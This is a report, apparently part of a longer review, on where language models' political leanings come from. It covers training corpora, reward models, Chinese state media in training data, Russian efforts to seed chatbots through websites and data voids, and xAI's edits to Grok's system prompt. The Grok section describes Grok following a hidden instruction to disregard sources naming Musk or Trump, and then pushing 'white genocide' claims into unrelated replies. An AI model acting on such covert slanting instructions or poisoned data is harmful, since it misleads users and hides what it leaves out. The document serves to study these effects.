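Ceron and colleagues studied the training data of three larger models. OLMo 3 was trained first on a corpus called Dolma 3 and then on Dolmino 3, which is smaller and more carefully filtered. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia on the Pile. They chose these model families because their corpora mostly do not overlap, so shared pages alone could not explain a similar result in all three.

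The corpora are too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples using reservoir sampling. In this method, a program fills the sample with the first documents it reads. Each later document may replace a random one in the sample, with a probability that falls as the program reads more, so every document in the corpus has the same chance of ending up in the sample. The researchers aimed for 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other sets. They excluded collections of code and mathematics and removed non-English text.

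Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, the left or right label counted. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label counted. The neutral label covered non-political documents, such as recipes, as well as balanced political reports.

| Training text | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
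|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 473,837 | 18,196 | 10,260 | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 188,107 | 5,758 | 3,472 | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 194,335 | 6,089 | 2,676 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 174,849 | 7,807 | 3,060 | 2.6 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 3,289 | 523 | 6.3 |
| Ranked pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 4,205 | 941 | 4.5 |

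For Dolma 3, the ratio is 18,196 ÷ 10,260 ≈ 1.77. Left- and right-leaning documents together make up 6.0% of the sample, compared with an average of 5.4% for the four pre-training corpora. Both groups covered the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy were more typical of the left-leaning documents, while taxation, gun laws and Christianity were more typical of the right-leaning ones.

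The labels contain many errors. On 2,923 news articles that people had classified, the two models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 documents from a Dolma corpus, they found 89% and 81%. They labeled most of the left-leaning articles they missed as neutral, so the true imbalance is probably larger than the table shows. Correcting for missed documents raises Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25 using the news figures (1.77 × 0.75 ÷ 0.59), or to about 1.95 using the Dolma figures.

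Neutral documents wrongly labelled as political are harder to correct for. The models gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be far lower for ordinary web pages, because otherwise the models would have labelled much more than 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But about 94% of the sample was neutral, so even a 1% error rate would account for roughly a sixth of the documents labelled political. The estimate that about 5% of documents are political is therefore less secure than the finding that more of them lean left than right.

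The researchers also matched documents' web addresses against a list of 94 popular American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matching documents in the three corpora that record addresses. This check only included documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right, although the researchers describe it as free of the classifier. The list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so some of the imbalance may arise because most of the popular news sites that a crawler collects lean left by this measure.

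### Why the example answers are more lopsided

The smaller share of political documents in post-training, about 2.5%, is unsurprising, since most of that material teaches a model to carry out tasks. The most frequent topics suggest a different reason for the stronger skew. Several consist of words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect", alongside "user", "request" and "assistant". These documents are probably answers that decline to repeat a stereotype or that recommend tolerance, and the classifier would tend to label them as left-leaning. On the web, opinion pieces against gun control or higher taxes partly offset such text, but post-training data contains few of them.

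If this is right, part of the skew comes from safety training, and people will disagree about whether refusing to mock a minority is a left-wing position. The ratio is also sensitive because the counts are small. The example answers for the previous model, OLMo 2, included 2,863 left-leaning documents and 242 right-leaning ones, or nearly twelve to one, so a few hundred more right-leaning documents would have changed the ratio a great deal.

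### Comparing the text with the models

To compare text with models, Ceron and colleagues measured the stance of each on eight issues: environmental protection, social welfare, a liberal society, open foreign policy, liberal economic policy, law and order, restrictive financial policy and restrictive migration policy. For a corpus, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. The stance is

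(supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing).

In the Pile, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed it. The stance, calculated as the difference between the two counts divided by their total, was 524 ÷ 1,418 ≈ 0.37.

To measure a model's stance on a policy, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They scored each relevant statement 1 if agreeing with it supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. They then multiplied this score by the model's average response, on the scale from −1 to 1 described earlier, and averaged the results over all the relevant statements. For example, a model that always agreed with free childcare (1 × 1) and leaned halfway against a cut in benefits (−1 × −0.5) would have a stance on welfare of (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

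The models broadly supported environmental protection, welfare, a liberal society and open foreign policy, and mostly opposed the policies on the other side. Their stances closely followed those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was 0.92 between Dolma 3 and the base version of OLMo 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many unusable answers. Five of the seven comparisons behind the average involve versions of OLMo 3, so the average mostly describes one model family.

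The best evidence on when the stances form comes from OLMo 3, whose base version already took the same sides as the finished versions. The base version had no statistically clear stance on two of the eight issues, partly because base models are bad at answering questions. The example answers leaned more strongly than the pre-training text on five issues, and the ranked pairs did so on three. Even so, the correlation rose only from 0.91 with the last pre-training corpus to 0.96 with the example answers. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing lean, though this conclusion rests on OLMo 3 alone.

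### How far the correlation can be trusted

A correlation over eight issues is imprecise. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and for Pythia it includes zero.

The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to reach. The study treats four of the policies as left-leaning and four as right-leaning. Suppose a corpus scored 0.3 on each of the left-leaning policies and −0.3 on the others, while a model scored 0.6 and −0.6. The correlation would be 1, even though they shared only a general lean to the left. A figure of 0.88 is therefore good evidence that text and models lean the same way, but weaker evidence that they match issue by issue. However, most of the corpora and most of the models took their weakest stance on law and order, which a general lean alone would not predict.

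The correlation also cannot show that each model learned its stances from its own corpus. The four pre-training corpora are so similar (0.96 on average, and 0.997 between Falcon 2's RefinedWeb and Pythia's Pile) that Falcon 2 would have matched Pythia's corpus about as well as its own. This similarity helps explain why models from different developers have similar politics, and it suggests that the usual differences in filtering change the political leaning of web text very little. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) offers some independent support for a link between models' positions and those in their training text. It found a strong correlation between the two on 32 US Supreme Court cases, which covered subjects such as abortion and voting rights.

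Another problem is that language models did the labelling. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared models with human experts on 9,830 news articles. A more favourable tone towards Trump moved the experts' labels 0.135 of a category to the right, GPT-4o mini's 0.255 and Llama 3.3's 0.316. Across the clearly partisan topics, models without special training overstated such effects two- to threefold, though they usually got the direction right. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) found that naming a party changed how models judged a political statement, even when the party was centre-left or centre-right, whereas people had shown this bias only with extreme parties.

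The classifiers in Ceron and colleagues' study are newer and did better on news articles than Chatterjee's untrained models, but their instructions could have led them to make a similar mistake. The instructions listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the ordinary name of the tax. The classifiers could therefore have labeled a dry article on inheritance law as left-leaning.

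The instructions also defined left and right by the views of Democrats and Republicans, whereas the statements put to the models came from European voting websites. This matters most for open foreign policy, which includes support for trade and alliances. The study counts it as left-leaning, but many European conservatives favour both trade and alliances. On a German or Polish scale, some of the documents it labels left-leaning would be centre-right.

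The language of a question can also change where a model appears on such a scale. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) tested eight models on the Political Compass, and all of them scored left of centre in English. GPT-4.1 mini's economic score was 0.49 further right in Czech than in English, on a scale from −1 to 1. Czech text may have a different political balance, but Ceron and colleagues' figures can't show this because they cover only English.

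### Do human ratings add the lean?

The main rival explanation is that the lean comes from the people who rate answers during post-training. The OpinionQA study described earlier fits this, because OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal and well-educated Americans than its base models were. Developers often use the ratings to train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater would prefer. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the first answer wins is

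e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The chatbot then learns to write answers with high scores, including any political preference the reward model has picked up.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, one from the left and one from the right on the same topic. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The preference was strong on climate change, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored higher.

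The researchers then trained their own reward models, using Pythia base models in three sizes and four sets of true and false statements. The sets contained very little political material, and the researchers removed what they found. Still, 11 of the 12 combinations gave higher scores to left-leaning statements, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. Raters' political views are unlikely to explain this, because the models were trained only to score true statements above false ones. Differences in style between the true and false statements probably explain the result for only one of the four sets. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open, but the Pythia models had already been trained on the Pile, which leans left.

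Later work makes that explanation more plausible. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on identical ratings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed during training, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 rated pairs. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. The study shows that a reward model's values come partly from pre-training, but it does not directly explain a political lean, because the differences it found are not between left and right.

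*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also raises some doubt about whether reward models lean left at all. It compared seven of them with the answers of American survey respondents and found that they agreed best with people from the South who had less formal education, a group that is not typically liberal. Yet at least two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, were among the three that favoured left-leaning statements in Fulay and colleagues' test. The two tests measure different things. Fulay and colleagues compared the scores of two partisan statements, while Elle turned the scores for all the options in a survey question into percentages and compared them with a group's spread of answers. In Elle's test, a reward model that scored the options almost equally could look most like the most divided group without sharing its politics.

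In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of post-training more directly. They trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, first on example answers and then on ranked pairs of answers, and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged each reply to be supportive, opposed or neutral.

The example answers had a large effect early in training. One set, WildChat, consists of conversations with an older OpenAI model, and 72% of its relevant documents took no side. After training on it, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Another set, Alpaca, contains mostly supportive answers, and the same model became more supportive of immigration after training on it. A developer who uses an earlier model's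 answers as examples can therefore pass on that model's political leanings unintentionally.

Training on ranked pairs usually changed the model much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in two popular datasets mostly expressed similar values and differed in tone, length or style. Human or automated raters who choose the clearer of two neutral answers do not teach the model a political view. With one training method, though, the pairs raised the model's support for action on climate change by 27 points.

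The researchers then created pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was consistently preferred, training the small Llama model with a common method called direct preference optimization raised its support on immigration by 53 points. Another method, which penalises departures from the earlier model, left its support almost unchanged. Ratings can therefore add a political lean if the pairs offer a political choice, raters consistently choose one side and the training method allows the model's answers to change enough. The large companies do not publish their ratings, so it is unknown whether this happens there.

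### What post-training does to an existing lean

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo before and after post-training. Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it reversed the direction of the bias on a few, such as stay-at-home parenting.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had the base and finished versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model complete 84 prompts. The base model wrote in partisan voices from both sides. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", and also wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The finished model listed arguments or described the policy neutrally. The base model could still lean left, because a model that continues text in whichever voice the prompt suggests will, on average, use the more common voice more often.

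Tam also found that the finished model still represented the difference between Republican and Democratic text internally, even though its answers no longer showed it. She suggests that the left lean in many studies may result from tests that force a model to agree or disagree. This objection also applies to Ceron and colleagues' stances. But forced choices cannot fully explain the lean, because when the Washington Post test was repeated without its writing instructions, about a third of GPT-5.5's free-text answers still gave only left-leaning arguments.

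A lean that post-training has hidden can also return after a little further training. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. One version of the answers favoured free markets and moved the model right, while another favoured intervention and moved it left. The shifts extended to subjects the answers had not covered, including criminal justice and the environment. Including five of the examples in the original model's instructions moved it in the same direction, but less far.

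Like Feng and colleagues' experiment, this one shows causation, because the questions were the same and the answers differed only in slant. It also helps explain how a few thousand political documents in post-training could have an effect despite the far larger number in pre-training. A model trained on much political writing has learned which opinions tend to go together, so a narrow set of examples can shift many of them at once. Such training can also have severe side effects, as when the model trained on free-market answers became more likely to produce extreme statements of both the right and the left.

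*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) instead attributes models' left-leaning bias to the aims of post-training. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the essay argues that these aims rest on norms that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. The many example answers about stereotypes and inclusion fit this argument. But it cannot explain why OLMo 3 already leaned left before any post-training, and "inevitability" seems too strong given that Graham and colleagues moved models to the right.

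The evidence therefore suggests that the general direction of a model's political bias comes from pre-training, at least in open models, and that training on example answers is the stage that most easily strengthens, hides or redirects it. A decisive test would train the same model from scratch twice, on corpora that differed only in political balance, and then give both versions identical post-training.

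## State-controlled media in training data

Where a government controls the press, officials plan much of what appears in print, whereas nobody planned the balance of left and right on the English-language web. The text officials plan also ends up in training corpora, so a chatbot can repeat the government's views even if its developer is in another country and has no obligation to that government.

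Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gathered evidence of this in six studies, the first five of them about China. They argue that the Chinese state influences American models by publishing a great deal of text that is free to read and copy, and by censoring criticism the models would otherwise have learned from. The state controls models made in China more directly, through binding rules on political content.

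### Chinese state text in an open corpus

For the first study, the researchers collected text they could trace to the Chinese state. They used 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They call this text "state-coordinated media".

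They then looked for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese-language documents of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. A program listed every five-word sequence in each document and scored the overlap between two documents from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (identical lists). For example, two documents with 400 different sequences each, 80 of them shared, would score 80 ÷ 400 = 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

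About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the average.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were mostly other web pages that contained some official wording, often alongside unrelated material. The training data therefore usually didn't identify the source of the wording. Models also keep no record of where a phrase came from, so a user who asks about the Party Congress may get the Publicity Department's phrasing in the same neutral voice as any other answer.

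Waight and colleagues report that documents matching state text were about 41 times as common as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which made up 0.0402% of the corpus. This comparison overstates the difference because it includes state text found on any site but Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied text from both sources, using collections of similar size, the ratio was 12 to one.

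### Phrases that commercial models remember

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so the second study tested whether their models could reproduce text from state-coordinated media. A model can rarely reproduce a long phrase unless the phrase appeared repeatedly in its training data. The researchers selected the 1,000 phrases of 20 words most typical of state-coordinated media, and another 1,000 most typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave the first ten words of each to GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, with the temperature at zero. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending differed from the real one by less than 0.4 on a scale where 0 means identical.

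The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for the ordinary phrases. The state phrases were also less predictable by a statistical measure, so the models probably hadn't just guessed them. This is good evidence that the training data included state text, but the percentages don't show how much, because the researchers had picked the most distinctive phrases. A model can also memorise a slogan without becoming more likely to agree with it.

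### Training a model on state news

The third study tested whether state text changes a model's opinions. The researchers continued the pre-training of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news articles, a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers with similar topics and dates, and a third on Chinese web pages that did not match any state text. They used up to 64,000 documents for each version, then gave all three the same post-training in English.

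The researchers gave the new versions and the original model 144 prompts about China. GPT-4o judged which of the two answers was more favourable to the Chinese government, so a result of 50% would mean no change. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable, but less so.

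The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative, because both came from a controlled press and covered similar events. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news also answered no and described China as a democratic country.

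Like Feng and colleagues' experiment with partisan text, this one shows causation, but the slanted text came last in training, when it has the most influence. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to offset it. Waight and colleagues call the result a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely their experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

The effect was strongest when the researchers asked questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the articles. It was progressively weaker in traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share fewer and fewer characters or word pieces with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also changed. If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, they should also answer more favourably about China in Chinese than in English.

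### The same question in two languages

The fourth study tested this prediction by putting 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system to GPT-3.5 in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the one more favourable to China without knowing which was which. On average, 75.3% of them chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

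A larger version used 828 prompts about six countries. On questions about China, the answer in Chinese was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For Russia and North Korea, the figures ranged from 53.5% to 77.8%, while there was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States. Language models from the same company judged the answers, which could have distorted the results, but correcting the results with human ratings made little difference.

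Researchers tend to write blunter questions than ordinary users do, so the fifth study used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from WildChat conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models were again more favourable in Chinese. In a separate sample of political requests from WildChat, half were for text such as a school essay or a work document, so official wording from a chatbot could easily end up in what people write under their own names.

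The questions in these two studies differed only in language, so the studies show that language changes the answer, but they do not establish why. Chinese speakers might write more favourably about China even without censorship, English-language writers might be unusually critical, or the companies might train their models differently in the two languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies together.

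### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, not including China, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The researchers put 4,941 prompts, about 134 per country, to the same four models in both English and the national language. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders compiles. The less free the press, the more answers in the national language favoured the government. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the English answers were slightly more so.

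This is a correlation between countries, and countries with a controlled press differ from those with a free press in many other ways. English-language newspapers may also write more harshly about authoritarian governments, which would widen the gap even if text in the local language were balanced. To check this, the researchers replaced English with Spanish and Chinese, and the pattern held except for Claude 3 Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in each national language, so the models were not simply more positive about every government in those languages.

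The study covered only languages of a single country because one government can dominate them most easily. Cuba's government controls the Cuban press, but a model that answers in Spanish has also learned from newspapers in Spain, Mexico and Argentina. A model that answers in Turkmen has few such alternative sources. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be greatest where an institution produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. Their small study of vaccination schedules suggests that the same applies to public health agencies, so the mechanism would not depend on censorship or bad intentions.

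*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the web's text in each language comes from state media. It searched FineWeb-2, a multilingual training corpus, for the websites of state and public broadcasters, newspapers and news agencies. It separated outlets whose content the state controls from those with editorial independence, such as the BBC. The last column below multiplies the first two figures.

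| Language | Pages from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those pages | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

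A large share of state media is therefore not always a sign of propaganda, as Norwegian shows, nor does it always come from the local government. The list has classed Radio Free Asia as controlled since 2025. The US government funds the outlet, which has published in Uyghur, so the Uyghur figure may include US as well as Chinese state media.

Li and colleagues found a state media share of only 0.2% for Chinese, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two figures are compatible because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues searched for copied wording on any site. Most of the matching pages were on other sites, so counts by website probably understate how far state text has spread, perhaps greatly.

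State media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but state-controlled outlets' share of those pages had risen to 93%, from 39% in 2013. Under the outlets' 2022 classifications, the rise is somewhat smaller, from 33% to 82%. The share last rose sharply from late 2024, mainly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect training text, while controlled outlets mostly did not. A public broadcaster that blocks AI companies from collecting its articles may therefore increase the share of the remaining news that comes from governments that want theirs copied.

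### Newer models

The original audits ran between November 2023 and February 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated several of the studies in 2026. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, all nine newer models gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

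This time a panel of six models from different developers judged the answers. The researchers left out any question that a model had refused in either language, because a refusal usually loses to a real answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%, so the results for those two models come from a narrower set of questions.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English answer only 59% of the time. Its English answers already praised China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", which left little room for the Chinese ones to be more favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* describes a further test that compares different models' answers in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Comparing a model's answers across languages can therefore miss a slant that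 is present in all of them.

Messing, one of the study's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers in the newer models across the 37 countries and China. He also reports that newer models complete far more of the state phrases than older ones. Larger models generally memorise more, but part of this increase may come from changes to the test. As *Memorization Evidence* explains, the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They counted a match anywhere in the output, so a longer answer had more chances to contain one.

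### The Pravda network

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, but predicts future attempts. Others believe Russia has already started, and point to Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

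The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The organisation called this "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Its researchers wrote, as quoted by Nukta, that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems".

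NewsGuard's test does not support such a strong statement. It found that chatbots repeated some of the network's claims, but they may have picked these up from web searches rather than from training. The distinction matters because an operator can block a website from search results far more easily than it can retrain a model.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues favour the explanation based on search. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 English prompts to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three were about widely debunked claims, and five were about obscure details that only Pravda sites had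 reported.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, almost entirely in answers to the NewsGuard prompts and the obscure ones. Many answers that cited the network warned that its claims were unverified, although about a third treated the network as one side of "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

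Their evidence that chatbots rarely repeat the network's claims on well-covered subjects is fairly good, though it rests on only 13 prompts. Their case against the grooming explanation is weaker. They reason that a successful campaign would lead chatbots to cite the network on many kinds of question, but anyone trying to mislead a chatbot would have good reason to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Deliberate manipulation can therefore work by exploiting data voids.

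The test also provides little evidence about training. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link to do so, so the other 17 must have had another basis. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 but hardly ever cited the network. It may have relied on other websites, its training data, or the wording of the question. Asking the same model the same questions with web search off would help separate these explanations.

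Later studies found higher rates, probably in large part because they chose different questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) concentrated on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims. Another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

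The researchers chose questions likely to bring up Russian propaganda, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary users see it. The high rates in data voids do suggest that chatbots evaluate sources poorly when few are available. Demos also warns of false material on websites that look trustworthy, which operators would find harder to block than a network whose addresses are known.

Search can also bring state media into an answer without any false claim or secret network. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and three other models state media articles before asking them about 251 disputed territories. Articles from one claimant's outlets moved the answers towards that country's position. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English, and so written for foreigners. Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent between languages, but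 the answers also agreed less often with Wikipedia about who controls each territory.

There is now stronger evidence that some Russian organisations intend to influence chatbots than that they have succeeded. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through reference sites that resemble Wikipedia, including one about Armenian politics, and through a German project of about 200,000 pages. The company built at least three such sites before the hosting provider blocked them. Such documents warrant some caution because, as Alyukov and colleagues note, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

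Some developers have filtered their training data without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose makers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Excluding a list of websites would miss text that other sites had copied, which was the usual case in the Chinese corpus. The makers also filtered Russian-language pages by topic, reasoning that most of them come from inside Russia and are subject to its legal restrictions. Filtering by topic can catch copies, but it may also remove work by independent Russian writers on the same subjects, much as the C4 blocklist removed harmless writing about gay people.

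## Grok and the instructions its owner gave it

A chatbot's owner can influence its answers by editing the system prompt, whereas a government that wants to influence foreign chatbots through its press has to publish a great deal of text and wait for developers to collect it. Grok is the best-documented case of an owner doing this, because xAI changed its instructions often, published many of them and let the chatbot answer in public. Users of X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns, can tag Grok under a post to ask whether a claim is true. Anyone can read the reply, so people usually noticed quickly when an instruction had unintended effects.

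### An early lean to the left

xAI launched Grok in November 2023, and Musk presented it as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. The next month, the researcher David Rozado gave it some of the political questionnaires he had already tried on ChatGPT, and the results were broadly similar. He told the Washington Post, whose story the Press Herald also ran, that both models had probably learned from similar text from the internet. This fits the close resemblance that Ceron and colleagues later found between training corpora.

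Musk replied that one of Rozado's charts exaggerated the problem, but said xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did. Business Insider reports that Musk also called some questions in the Political Compass "outright ridiculous", including one on whether whatever is good for the most successful corporations is ultimately good for everyone. His objection to such forced choices was reasonable. He still accepted that Grok leaned left, and according to The Decoder he blamed an internet "overrun with woke nonsense".

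Any early adjustment had little visible effect. In a larger study, first presented in January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 models. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reports that Grok again scored left of centre, though Rozado may have tested it before xAI changed anything.

### Two changes that xAI called unauthorised

In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, X users asked it who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users read the system prompt, so they could confirm this, as Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

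Grok can look up sources before it answers, and the instruction required it to disregard any that accused either man of spreading misinformation. It could still write about misinformation at length without naming Musk, and a reader who saw only the answer would not have known that anything was missing.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its chief engineer, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone. He said that Musk had not been involved, and that xAI had removed the sentence as soon as users pointed it out. When Nolan questioned Grok for her article, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation". Babuschkin also said the episode showed the benefit of keeping prompts public. This is fair, since users of a chatbot with a secret prompt would have had much more trouble proving that such a sentence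 existed.

The second change was more noticeable. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok replied to questions about HBO Max, Medicaid and a baseball player's salary with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters for more than a day, then announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

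xAI did not name the person or publish the sentence. The only available wording comes from Grok, which told users that its instructions were to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* warns against relying on this, because language models can invent such details. The wording does match what Grok did, and Grok's account of its February instruction had been correct, so it is plausible but unconfirmed.

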